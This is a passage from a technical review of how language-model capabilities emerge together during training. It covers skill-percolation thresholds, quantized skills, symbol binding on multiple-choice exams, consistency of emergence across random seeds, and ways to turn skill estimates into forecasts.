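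As in Nayak and Varshney's theory of how skills combine, separate clusters of points suddenly merge into one large cluster once there are enough links, and many unseen pairs become inferable at about the same time. For *E* entities and *K* properties, the number of links at which this happens is roughly

√(*E* × *K*)

With 100 entities and 10,000 properties, the threshold is about 1,000 of the million possible links. With 40,000 properties, it is about 2,000. If training introduces new pairs at a steady rate, quadrupling the properties should double the training steps before the transition.

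The experiments matched this prediction for the descriptive constraints, whose transition moved in proportion to the square root of *K*. Accuracy later reached 30% to 35%, whereas the researchers estimated that memorising pairs would have allowed at most 20%. Few theories predict how far an emergence point will move, and this is the clearest example for a skill that several tasks share.

The theory did not work for unscrambling. The number of training steps before the network began to unscramble descriptive sentences grew in proportion to *K* to the power 1.5, where *K* is the number of properties. The exponent rose to nearly 2 when the researchers doubled the number of entities, and they have no explanation for these results. At an exponent of 1.5, a network with four times as many properties to learn needs twice as many steps to learn the constraints but eight times as many to start using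 them for unscrambling. A skill and a task that depends on it can therefore emerge close together on one dataset and far apart on another. Knowing the shared structure was enough to predict which tasks would emerge late, but not how long the delay would be.

*In-Context Algebra* (2025) reports a similar sequence in models trained on equations from abstract algebra. The models first learned where to put equals signs and commas, then that combining two elements of a group always gives an element of the same group. At about the same time, they learned to favour the elements named in the question, which was enough to solve about half of the problems involving the identity element. They learned to solve problems that rely on associativity only after all the other mechanisms. As with SkillEval's links between skills, the order alone can't show whether these problems needed the other mechanisms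 or were just the hardest, which is why the experiment with extra properties is valuable.

### Discrete skills beneath a smooth curve

Ordinary text isn't labeled with the structures it contains. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that models learn a very large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge from it, called quanta. Under this proposal, a model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used quanta first.

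This would explain why the overall loss falls smoothly even if each skill is learned suddenly. Suppose the *k*-th most common skill is useful in a share of examples proportional to 1/*k*^(α+1). After a network learns the *n* most common skills, the loss it can still remove is roughly proportional to 1/*n*^α, the kind of smooth curve scaling laws describe. To test this, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on 500 artificial subtasks, with α set to 0.4. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones had an odd or even sum. The loss on each subtask dropped abruptly at a different time, while the average loss declined smoothly.

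The theory gives forecasters a further reason to match tasks for exposure in training. If frequency determines when a skill arrives, two unrelated skills that the training text uses equally often will arrive together. (Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, uses percolation to explain why the frequencies might follow such a pattern in the first place.)

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, add difficulty to the theory. They rank each missing skill by

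demand / conditional complexity

Demand is the share of examples that need the skill, and conditional complexity is how hard the skill is to learn given the skills the network already has. So a network can learn a rare skill early if it has already learned most of what that skill builds on.

One of the paper's experiments closely matches the case where only one skill is still missing. Each of 32 tasks combined a part of its own with a part that all the tasks shared. Each part had the value 0 or 1, and the answer was 0 only if both parts were 1. In the task the paper highlights, the loss fell to a plateau when the network learned the task's own part, then fell again when it learned the shared part. The plateau was at half a bit, which is exactly the loss expected from a network that has learned only one part. When that part is 0, it determines the answer, and when it is 1, both answers are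 equally likely.

The plateau would not show up in accuracy. A network that knows neither part can be right 75% of the time by always answering 1. Learning one part lowers its loss from 0.81 bits to 0.5 but leaves its accuracy at 75%. The task therefore follows DINA when scored by accuracy, with no gain until the network learns the last skill, but looks partly compensatory when scored by loss. A forecaster has to choose the score before choosing between these rules.

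In a related experiment, Minniti and colleagues changed only how often the network saw composite tasks relative to the simpler tasks they contained. When composites were 1.1 times as common, the network learned the simpler tasks first and could build on them. When composites were five times as common, it learned most of the composites first, probably without building on the simpler tasks. Because the composites contained the same simpler tasks in both cases, a task-to-skill map can correctly show what a task logically requires but still give a wrong prediction of what a particular network learns. So far, this work covers artificial logic problems and writing numbers as English words, but not ordinary language.

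Michaud and colleagues used gradients to look for quanta in a real language model. The gradient for a prediction shows how a small change to each weight would alter the loss on that prediction. Predictions that rely on the same part of the network should have similar gradients. They took 10,000 words or word fragments that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and confidently, and sorted them into 400 clusters by gradient. One cluster contained continuations of number sequences, which looks like a skill because the numbers themselves differed. Most of the other clusters contained predictions of a single word or symbol, usually for a consistent reason. These are less convincing evidence of skills because predictions of the same word may have similar gradients anyway.

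Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also note that sharp changes on single words could be noise, because they had only one run per model size.

The method puts each prediction in only one cluster, which is the bigger problem for forecasting joint emergence. On most words, the loss improved at several model sizes, which suggests that several skills contributed. The researchers call such examples polygenic, a term borrowed from genetics. Nearly every task in a forecast would be polygenic, because a task-to-skill map is meant to describe tasks that share one skill but differ in others.

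### Separating the skills within one example

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) uses a method called POLCA, which lets one example belong to several groups.

1. Save many checkpoints and record the loss on each example separately.
2. Choose a set of directions in weight space. A direction is a fixed combination of changes to the model's weights. At regular intervals, the researchers add the direction in which the average loss curves most sharply, keeping it at right angles to the earlier ones. They drop any direction along which training did not reduce the average loss.
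3. Divide each change in an example's loss among the directions. The share for one direction is roughly the slope of the example's loss in that direction times the distance the weights moved along it, with a small correction for curvature.
4. Add up the shares over time, which gives a separate curve for every example in every direction.
5. Within each direction, group the examples whose curves have similar shapes.

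Suppose the weights move 0.1 along direction A and 0.2 along direction B between two checkpoints. If an example's loss has a slope of −3 along A and 0 along B, its loss falls by 0.3, all from the movement along A. If a second example has slopes of −3 and −1, its loss falls by 0.3 from A and 0.2 from B. The two examples can therefore be in the same group for direction A but in different groups for direction B.

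Kangaslahti and colleagues tried this on a small network that learned to add three-digit numbers. The network learned the digit positions at different times, so grouping the ordinary loss curves separated the thousands digit from the tens digit. The grouping did not identify carrying, an obvious skill to look for in addition.

| What the researchers grouped | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a late jump |
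|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss curves | 51% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weight | 79% | 2% |
| Loss split by direction (POLCA) | 97% | 36% |

If the digits are random, 45% to 50% of tens and hundreds digits need a carry, so a group with 51% carries is little better than a random one. More than a third of POLCA's groups had a late jump, meaning one after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off. The ordinary curves showed no late jumps.

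This is good evidence that carrying into different columns depends on something shared that the network learned. It is weaker evidence that POLCA can discover unknown skills. The 97% is the best result from many groups in up to 50 directions, and the researchers found it using labels that already said which digits needed a carry. Even random directions produced a group with 90% carries, although they revealed far fewer late jumps. Someone without labels would have to recognise carrying by reading the examples.

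With a larger but still small model trained on Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 directions that reduced the loss gave at least one group with a simple grammatical description, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Predictions for some groups improved while predictions for others got worse. For example, they improved for noun phrases that rename the noun before them but got worse, by a smaller amount, for similar phrases in lists. Two capabilities that depend on the same part of a network can evidently interfere with each other as well as improve together.

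The model learned to carry at a specific point in training, but the ordinary loss curves barely showed it. Similarly, if two benchmark scores rise smoothly, their tasks may still share a skill that the model learned suddenly. The absence of a joint jump is therefore only weak evidence against a shared skill, at least when each task also depends on many other skills. Checking directly with POLCA would take a lot of computing resources for a large model, because it needs frequent checkpoints and repeated curvature calculations.

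### Benchmarks that rise above chance together

The best-known result for large models comes from Du and colleagues. Their three models all began to beat chance on MMLU, C-Eval, GSM8K and the Chinese GSM8K at a pre-training loss of about 2.2. They also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens, and these stayed close to chance on all four benchmarks. Models with the same loss performed similarly, whatever their size. A shared answer format, a shared skill and general progress could each explain why the four benchmarks had the same threshold.

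Answer format is the easiest to rule out as the only cause. RACE, a reading-comprehension exam, used multiple-choice questions with worked examples in the prompt, as MMLU did, but its scores rose from the start. GSM8K answers are numbers instead of letters, yet GSM8K had the same threshold as MMLU.

A shared skill is possible, but the evidence for it is weaker than four matching thresholds suggest. The four benchmarks are two English tests and their Chinese counterparts, so they cover only two kinds of task. Du and colleagues checked continuous scores only for the two exam benchmarks. GSM8K requires several steps of reasoning but is scored only on whether the final answer is exactly correct, so its flat start may come partly from the scoring. The saved checkpoints were also about 43 billion tokens apart, so the tasks' thresholds could still differ by a sizeable amount.

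Continuous scores can also mislead in the other direction. On a four-option test, a model that always puts full confidence in A has a Brier score of 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% has a score of 0.75. Du and colleagues point out that neither model has learned anything about the questions. A steady fall from 1.5 to 0.75 can therefore look like gradual progress on a task that the model still can't do.

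General progress fits the results best. A given loss predicted the same scores at every model size, and the four late benchmarks do seem harder than the other eight. But difficulty can explain why models learn those four late only if someone measures it separately. Calling MMLU hard because models learn it late would make the explanation circular.

To tell whether general progress or a mathematical skill is the cause, one could train models on different mixtures of data and compare them at the same loss on a common set of texts. If general progress is the cause, a model trained on much less mathematics should still begin to solve GSM8K problems at about the usual loss. If a mathematical skill is the cause, the model's GSM8K score should lag while its MMLU score stays about the same. Du and colleagues examined Meta's LLaMA models, which had different training data, but on question answering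 and common sense rather than on exams or mathematics.

There is already some evidence that the threshold can move. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave their models extra training, emergent behaviour largely vanished. If only overall loss mattered, that training should have had less effect. The figure of 2.2 is therefore better read as a property of one mixture of training data than of MMLU.

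Du's result is still useful for judging whether capabilities emerge together, because the usual relationship between each task's performance and the loss predicts the gap that general progress alone would produce.

### The multiple-choice format as a shared skill

Symbol binding, or matching an answer to its letter on a multiple-choice test, is a skill unrelated to the test's subject. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) reports that the model does this in a separate step from choosing the answer. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity could predict which option it would choose as soon as it had processed the last option, but could predict the letter only later, closer to the point where the model answers.

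Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions on a history test and 50% of those on a chemistry test, but has not learned symbol binding. It guesses and scores about 25% on both tests. Once it learns symbol binding, it correctly answers the questions it knows and guesses on the rest. Its history score rises to 70% and its chemistry score to about 63%.

By every standard used so far, this is joint emergence from a shared skill. Binding was the last missing skill for both tests, the jump would still appear under continuous scoring, and a task-to-skill map with a column for binding would predict it. But the model has learned no history or chemistry. A forecast that the two scores would rise together would be correct, but it would be wrong to infer from it that knowledge of the two subjects emerges together. The same could happen with any skill that several benchmarks require but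 real uses do not.

Researchers can check for this in several ways:

- Test binding alone. Wiegreffe and colleagues use questions whose answer is in the prompt, such as one that states that corn is yellow and then asks what colour it is. If scores on these jump at the same checkpoint as the exam scores, binding is the likely cause.
- Reorder the options. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) compares models by how consistently they choose the same answer across different orders. Four options have 24 possible orders, and a model that always says "A" would pick each answer in only six of them.
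- Ask the same questions without options, and see whether those scores jump as well.

The last check matters because recognising an answer is often easier than producing it. Elhelo and colleagues compared facts that a model first learned to recognise, as in multiple choice, with facts that it first learned to produce. The recognised facts appeared in another format by the expected checkpoint in 3% to 42% of cases, depending on the formats, compared with 40% to 90% for the produced facts. These ranges exclude true-or-false questions as the second format. A jump in multiple-choice scores is thus a poor sign that a model can use the same knowledge in other formats, and a jump in scores on open questions is a better one.

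Binding may itself depend on a broader skill. The 2022 paper found that models trained on code were better at binding, and suggests that code provides practice because programs constantly refer to items by a label or position. If so, more code in the training data could raise scores on many unrelated exams at once, and readers could easily mistake this for general progress.

### Joint gains after pre-training

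Developers now make many of their improvements after pre-training, by fine-tuning models on instructions or by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. There is little evidence on whether related capabilities jump together at this stage. The experiments on artificial languages, logic problems and addition all followed a network learning from scratch. Elhelo and colleagues included post-training, but only three of their 105 checkpoints came from it, which is too few to show which facts or formats improved together.

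The results from pre-training may not hold after instruction tuning. Du and colleagues note that instruction tuning can improve performance on tasks it did not include, such as MMLU and GSM8K. A model can therefore cross an emergence point without any fall in its pre-training loss, and a forecast based on that loss would miss it.

Gains may spread more widely after post-training, at least when it teaches models to reason before answering. Elhelo and colleagues located small sets of weights that a model needed to recall a fact in one format. In one set of tests, on which country a landmark is in, switching off these weights lowered accuracy in that format by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Switching off the weights for a different format lowered accuracy by at most 8% when the model answered directly, but by 11% to 31% when it reasoned.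 Reasoning seems to let a model draw on knowledge that it otherwise uses only for other kinds of question, so training that improves reasoning might raise scores in several formats at once. This is an inference from finished models, since the researchers did not train any of them to reason better.

Minniti and colleagues studied the effect of teaching a missing skill in a very simple setting. Networks learning to write numbers in words often failed on numbers with zeros in the middle, such as 3002. The researchers wrote a program for the task and trained a network to imitate its intermediate steps as well as its answers. Accuracy on these numbers rose from 62% to 89%, and on another difficult set from 51% to 90%. Both sets probably improved because the network learned a better procedure. But the researchers taught all the steps at once, so we can't tell which step the two sets had in common.

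To test properly whether a shared skill makes tasks improve together in large models, researchers could start with several copies of one checkpoint. They would train some copies by reinforcement learning on a task that needs the suspected skill, and the others on an equally hard task that doesn't. During training, they would also measure both groups on two tasks that neither group trains on, one that needs the skill and one that doesn't. If the untrained task that needs the skill improves only in the first group, and at the same time as the trained task, the shared skill is a good explanation. If both untrained tasks improve in both groups, the models have more likely picked up a general habit, such as checking their work.

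## Checking whether the order and timing repeat across models and training runs

A skill that makes performance on two tasks rise sharply together in one training run is useful to a forecaster only if something similar happens in the next model. Models might learn tasks in the same order, and they might learn tasks that share a skill at nearly the same time in every run, even if the training step at which this happens changes. There is good evidence for the first pattern but very little yet for the second, which forecasts of joint emergence depend on.

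### A similar order in ten models

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* directly tests the implicit curriculum hypothesis, that models acquire skills in a stable order during pre-training and learn composite tasks after the simpler tasks they contain. The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. One simple task turns "run" into "running", another puts a word in capitals, and the composite of the two turns "run" into "RUNNING". The researchers built the composites themselves, so they knew the parts of each one, whereas SkillEval has to infer them.

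The researchers followed ten open models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, through up to a trillion tokens of training, and tested about 20 checkpoints of each. They counted a task as having emerged at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80%, and ranked the tasks within each model by when they emerged. Across the 45 pairs of models, the correlation between rankings averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying emerged first, followed by simple string operations, finding facts in a passage and working out whom a pronoun refers to. Logic and simple world knowledge came next, and multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came last.

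The order was similar despite a large difference in training data. Amber learned mostly from ordinary text and Crystal from a mixture with much more code, yet their rankings correlated at 0.87. The lowest correlation, 0.64, was between the largest OLMo-2 model and the smallest Pythia model, so the order may be less consistent between models of very different strength.

In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than either of its parts. It emerged before one part in 19 cases and before both in 3. If the order were random, the composite would come last in a third of cases, or about 25. The count of 54 somewhat overstates how often composites came last, because it includes ties, which are likely when checkpoints are tens of billions of tokens apart. All three cases in which the composite emerged before both parts involved giving a first letter. In the published examples, the simple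 version of that task starts from a whole sentence and the composites start from a single word, so the simple version may have been harder than the first-letter step in the composites.

### What a ladder of difficulty would explain

Differences in difficulty alone could explain a stable order without any shared skills, just as they could explain SkillEval's links between skills. Every model would learn easy tasks before hard ones, so the rankings would agree perfectly. Composites would also come after their parts, because doing two things correctly in a row is harder than doing either one. A one-ability model therefore predicts both main findings.

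The order also doesn't show how much training separates one task from the next, and a forecast of co-emergence depends on those gaps. Two models can learn ten tasks in the same order even if one learns the fourth and fifth at the same checkpoint and the other learns them 200 billion tokens apart.

The agreement depended heavily on how the researchers defined emergence.

| A task emerges when accuracy reaches | Mean rank correlation | Lowest | Highest |
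|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80%, for three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 50% of the model's own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

The researchers suggest that a weak model can reach half of its own poor best score early without being able to do the task, which would scramble the order. That is reasonable, but the treatment of unlearned tasks may also matter. The researchers put every task that a model never learned into one group at the end of its ranking. If two models failed to learn the same 30 of 90 tasks and learned the other 60 in unrelated orders, their rankings would still correlate at 0.69. A relative threshold largely removes that shared group, because a model can reach a fraction of its best score on a task even when that best score is poor. Part of the 0.81 may therefore come from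 models failing to learn the same tasks, rather than from learning the others in a similar order. Recalculating the correlation on only the tasks that both models learned would settle this.

### Predicting a learning curve from internal similarity

The same study has better evidence that some tasks have more in common than their difficulty. For each task, the researchers recorded a model's internal activity just before it answered, averaged over the prompts it got right. Tasks with similar averages presumably rely on similar computation. The researchers then hid the learning curve of one composite task and predicted it from the curves of the other tasks, giving more weight to tasks whose internal activity was similar to the hidden one's. Over 26 composites, the mean R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model, and the mean error was between 7 and 20 percentage points.

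R² here is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so it measures how well their shapes match, regardless of height. A prediction half as high as the real curve would still score a perfect 1. When the researchers predicted from simple tasks alone, R² for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86, but its mean error rose from 10 points to 24. The error grew for every model, by 13.5 points on average. Composite tasks evidently share something their parts lack, perhaps a need to chain steps, and a task-to-skill map would need a column for it.

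Most tasks improve during training, so even the average curve of all the other tasks would correlate with a hidden task's curve. A forecaster would want to know how much internal similarity adds to the prediction from that average. The method also needs a model that can already do the task, because it uses internal activity from correct answers. It might help predict when a new model will learn something an older model can do, but not when any model will first do something new.

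An experiment that changed what a model learns first comes closer to separating a shared skill from general progress. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a 254-million-parameter model on formal logical derivations before any ordinary text, then tracked 17 of the tasks from the implicit curriculum. Mean accuracy on these tasks reached 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than when training began with text. The gains were clearest on word forms, reading comprehension and composite tasks.

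A second model began with artificial bracket-matching languages instead. Both models finished with a perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, of 11.074, but mean accuracy on the 17 tasks was 87.4% for the model that started with logic and 80.3% for the one that started with brackets. Because the two models predict text equally well, general progress in predicting text can't explain this difference. The logic training must have taught something that several kinds of task use, although the experiment doesn't identify it. The choice of tasks also makes the method look somewhat better, because Cheng and colleagues kept only those that at least one of the specially prepared models had learned to 80%.

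### Chance in what a run learns, and when

Each model in the implicit curriculum study comes from a single training run, but repeating a run with another random seed can change the result completely. Zhao and colleagues found that runs split into successes and failures on addition, and they found a similar split on MMLU. For the MMLU test, they replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of a 500-million-parameter Qwen model with random weights, and retrained 80 such copies on a mixture of news and MMLU questions.

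With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most copies scored close to 0%, below the 25% that guessing would give, because they did not produce a valid option. With 10%, the copies fell into two groups, one near 0% and the other at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored at about the level of guessing or better. A larger Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached that level at 10%. The split on MMLU also appeared under a continuous measure of error, but the copies' ordinary training losses formed a single smooth cluster. Copies that predicted text about equally well could therefore differ in whether they had a particular skill.

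This experiment shows co-emergence across seeds, although Zhao and colleagues do not present it that way. A copy that scores near 0% on MMLU overall must score near 0% in almost all of its 57 subjects. The subjects failed together in some copies and recovered together in others because they all needed the same skill, answering in the required format. The example is less useful for forecasting because the shared skill was only a matter of format.

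Baherwani's string-copying runs showed that chance also affects timing. Larger models learned to copy earlier on average, and some of the smaller ones never did. Baherwani and colleagues also trained small networks to calculate 16 outputs, each from a different set of three inputs. The outputs were about equally hard, and networks with different seeds learned them in different orders.

That last result helps explain how the rank correlation can be 0.81 when chance has so much influence. The implicit curriculum runs from copying a string to multi-step arithmetic. Chance is unlikely to reverse the order of tasks that far apart, but it can easily reverse two tasks of similar difficulty. Forecasts of co-emergence are often about tasks of similar difficulty, and the stable order is least helpful for those.

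### Testing co-emergence across random seeds

Capabilities can emerge together even if the timing varies randomly between training runs. If a language model always learns to track quantities after the other skills needed for the program-reading task A and the ledger task B, performance on both tasks will jump together in every run, perhaps at step 40,000 in one and step 90,000 in another.

The best available test of whether capabilities A and B share a skill is to compare training runs that differ only in their random seed. The models in these runs have the same size, architecture and training text. If A and B both emerge early in some runs and both emerge late in others, differences in scale or training material can't be the reason. Those two explanations are the hardest to exclude when comparing finished models from different developers.

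The expected correlation depends on when the shared skill arrives. Under Okawa and colleagues' simple process, tasks A and B emerge together in about a third of runs, and their emergence points would correlate at about 0.47 across runs. The correlation would approach 1 if the shared skill almost always arrived last, and would be about zero if it always arrived first, because the skills the tasks don't share, Python and bookkeeping, would then determine the timing. Two tasks with a correlation of zero may therefore still share a skill, but that skill won't help to forecast when they arrive.

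Capabilities that share skills need not emerge at exactly the same time. When Baherwani and colleagues gave 410-million-parameter models several strings to copy, copying improved abruptly at a different training step for each string. Yet the models used many of the same attention heads, the components that pick out earlier tokens. The overlap between the most important heads for two strings averaged 0.229, where 1 means identical sets and chance would give 0.048. The researchers suggest that a model may learn a procedure once but learn separately when to apply it. Lubana and colleagues saw a similar delay between learning a rule in their artificial language and using it to unscramble sentences.

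The models needed for a test across seeds already exist. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained the five smallest Pythia models with nine new seeds each, varying both the starting weights and the order of the data. Including the original models, there are 50 runs with 154 checkpoints each. The broad phases of learning repeated well, with models of every size beginning to give non-random answers at around step 1,000. But agreement between seeds on individual answers was only moderate, settling at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

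No study seems to have measured whether the emergence points of two tasks move together across these runs. Baherwani and colleagues have emergence steps for four tasks across the same seeds, but they report each task separately. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) has the closest design. It follows nine seeds of the smallest Pythia model through every checkpoint, mainly to see whether the ability to distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word appears at about the same time as the attention heads that may support it. It also includes another language task, so its data might allow a comparison of two abilities.

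With only ten seeds at a single model size, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level. Pooling all 50 runs, after subtracting the average for each size, lowers that threshold to about 0.29, although some of the smallest models will never learn the tasks. The test needs easy tasks because these models perform at chance on harder benchmarks such as WinoGrande. Copying a string and completing a word that appeared earlier in the text, two of Baherwani's tasks, would be a natural pair because both require finding an earlier match.

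Unstable training runs could also make unrelated tasks look linked, because a loss spike could set back every task in a run at once. Van der Wal and colleagues identified two 410-million-parameter runs with sudden loss spikes and unusual final accuracy. Researchers should check the correlation with and without those runs.

### Dominoes: how unrelated skills become linked

Even in a healthy run, the timing of unrelated skills can be linked because they compete. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that small networks often start to learn one skill just as they finish another. In one experiment, a network trained on two unrelated tasks, one of them ten times as common as the other. The rarer task took about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times as long one might expect, and progressed rapidly only after the network had finished learning the more common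 one.

The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes in the weights, explains this. Adam, the usual optimiser, adjusts for the size of the error signal, and a simplified version uses only the signal's sign. Suppose the common skill pushes a weight up by 0.9 and the rare skill pushes it down by 0.1. The total is +0.8, so the weight goes up and the rare skill has no effect. Once the network has learned the common skill, that skill's push fades, and the rare skill determines which way most weights move.

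Liu and colleagues describe this as competition for a limited resource. At any moment, skill *i* receives this share of the network's learning:

pᵢuᵢ / (Σⱼ pⱼuⱼ + N₀)

- pᵢ is how often the skill occurs in training.
- uᵢ is the part of the skill that the network has not yet learned, which falls from 1 to 0.
- N₀ is learning effort that goes to no skill at all.

If two skills have frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1 and no effort is wasted, the common skill receives 90% of the learning at first. When the network has learned 90% of the common skill, it has learned only 23% of the rare one. By the time it has learned 99% of the common skill, the rare one receives 87% of the learning. In the extreme case, where each skill is far more common than the next, the network learns them strictly one at a time, and each takes the same amount of time.

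Similar training text can also produce a stable order without shared skills. If the same skills appear at similar frequencies in each model's training text, the models learn them in the same order, even if no skill depends on the one before.

It also complicates the test across seeds. In the extreme case, the fourth skill arrives after four periods of learning and the fifth after five. If the length of each period varies at random between runs, the two arrival times share four periods and have a correlation of √(4/5), or 0.89. That is much higher than the 0.47 for tasks A and B, which do share a skill.

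An experiment with 100 seeds shows that such a link can occur in a real network. The network had to square two numbers, the second of which was zero in 99% of the examples. In almost every run, it took at least twice as long to learn the second square as the first. When the researchers divided the network into two unconnected halves, one for each number, the two times were about equal in most runs.

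Testing across seeds whether tasks A and B share a skill requires control pairs, which are pairs of tasks that emerge at about the same stage as A and B but do not share the suspected skill. The gap between two tasks' emergence points is then more informative than the correlation between those points, because skills learned one after another are always separated by a full period of learning, which varies from run to run. If the gap between A and B is consistently smaller and steadier than the gaps in the control pairs, a shared skill is a good explanation.

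Liu and colleagues used a similar control to test whether a network built on some tasks to learn another. In each of three tasks, the network had to determine whether a set of digits contained an odd number of ones. The first task used two digits, the second used two more and the third used all four. The network started to learn the third as soon as it had finished the first two. It might simply have learned the harder task after the easier ones without building on them, so the researchers replaced the third task with an equally complex one on four new digits. The network learned the replacement much later, which suggests that it had used the first two tasks to learn the original third one.

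It is unclear how far this applies to large language models. The equations assume that each training example needs only one skill, which is rarely true of ordinary text. The effect also depends on the optimiser. In simulations with plain gradient descent, the time needed to learn a skill grew roughly in proportion to its rarity, and when many skills had similar frequencies, the network learned them more in parallel.

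### Do correct answers rest on the prerequisites?

If skills build on one another, a finished model that can solve a hard problem should also be able to solve the easier problems it builds on. Knowledge space theory, from mathematical psychology, formally requires that a learner who has mastered a concept has also mastered all of its prerequisites. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, Cui, Do and Sachan (2026) tested whether eight language models met this requirement, using 4,118 school mathematics questions that 18,066 students had also worked on. GPT-4.1-mini matched each question to concepts from New York State's mathematics standards, which have a known prerequisite structure. One question counted as a prerequisite of another only if every concept in it was a prerequisite of some concept in the other. On average, a question had 16.4 prerequisite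 questions.

| Test-taker | Accuracy | Prerequisites of correct answers also answered correctly | Correct answers with every prerequisite met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 63.8% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.1% | 82.8% | 27.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0% | 84.9% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3 80B | 92.5% | 93.9% | 48.2% |
| Students | 79.6% | 93.6% | 72.7% |

Cui and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is fragmented. The last column shows a large gap between the students and the best model, but the measure is very demanding, since one slip among sixteen prerequisites is enough to fail it. A model that made independent errors at Qwen3's overall rate would get 16.4 questions in a row right only about 28% of the time. Much of the difference between models therefore comes from accuracy, and newer models would probably do better just by being more accurate. However, the students did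 better than Qwen3 despite being less accurate, so accuracy can't explain that difference.

The third column makes the students' lead harder to interpret, because the students and Qwen3 had met almost the same share of individual prerequisites. The students' failures may be clustered, as coherent knowledge would produce, so that fewer of their correct answers have a failed prerequisite. Or the students' figure may rest on fewer prerequisites, because a student usually attempts only some of the questions. If errors were independent, about five prerequisites per question would give the students' 72.7%, and about twelve would give Qwen3's 48.2%. Cui and colleagues do not explain how they counted prerequisites that a student never attempted, so the size of the real gap is uncertain.

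Labelling errors seem to matter less. In a manual check of 400 questions, the concept labels were right for 317. If errors are independent, only about 63% of the prerequisite links join two correctly labelled questions. But on the checked questions alone, the students met every prerequisite for 81.6% of their correct answers and the best model for 55.7%, about the same gap as on the full set. Both rates were higher than on the full set, partly because the checked questions had fewer prerequisites, 7.7 on average.

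A further test checked whether stronger test-takers correctly answer every question that weaker ones do. The overlap was almost perfect between groups of students with low, medium and high scores, but only 0.38 between GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete overlap. This comparison favours the students, because a group was marked correct on a question if more than half of its members got it right. That averages out individual students' slips, but each model's slips remained. Comparing individual students, or asking each model the same question many times, would be fairer.

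Showing three Qwen models three worked examples of prerequisite questions also helped little, changing their accuracy by less than one percentage point. Examples of similar questions helped more. This is weak evidence of fragmented knowledge, because a model that already knows a prerequisite gains little from seeing it again.

### Stable classes of task, unstable items

Models can learn classes of task in a stable order and still have a poor record on prerequisites, largely because that record is based on single questions. In the implicit curriculum, a task emerges when a model gets most of its items right. A model that has learned every prerequisite class in the correct order and answers 95% of the questions in each correctly will still miss at least one of 16 prerequisite questions 56% of the time. Likewise, the average accuracy of the PolyPythias is similar from seed to seed, but their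 individual answers often differ.

"Prerequisite" also has a different meaning in the two studies. A model can't reliably turn "run" into "RUNNING" without forming "running" and using capitals, because the composite task consists of those two steps. School standards record a sensible order for teaching mathematics, but a model may have memorised the answer to a hard problem or solve it by a method that schools teach later. Even the composite tasks emerged before at least one of their parts in 22 of 76 cases.

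Forecasters can trust the order in which models learn broad classes of task, each tested with many items, more than anything they infer from a single question. Solving one hard problem is poor evidence that a model has the skills usually taught before that kind of problem. A skill-attribute model should therefore treat school prerequisites as tendencies and allow some skill profiles that break them.

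## Turning skill estimates into a forecast for a group of capabilities

Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that a language model will be able to do both the Python task (A) and the ledger task (B) by the end of next year. Estimating it from a task-to-skill map takes five steps.

1. Name the tasks, the pass marks, the date and the models that count.
2. Estimate which of the required skills current models have, and how uncertain the estimates are.
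3. Project when the missing skills will arrive.
4. Use the map, with a rule for combining skills, to work out which tasks each possible set of skills makes solvable.
5. Give a probability for every combination of tasks, including none of them.

The first step involves several choices. One is which models count, since "any model" is an easier target than "this developer's next model". Another is how many attempts to allow, because a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

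The next three steps are harder. Three published methods help with them, though each was designed to predict scores on separate tasks rather than which capabilities will emerge together.

### Placing models on a few dimensions

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, took the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks. Principal component analysis reduced each model's scores to three numbers, which together carried about 97% of the variation. They then fitted a curve for each target task, which in its simplest form is

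accuracy = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

S₁ to S₃ are the model's three numbers, each task has its own β weights and α, and σ is the same S-shaped curve that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses. Within a model family, S₁ rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation. Families differ in how much capability they get from the same computation, so Ruan and colleagues convert every model's result into the computation that a Llama 2 model would need to match it.

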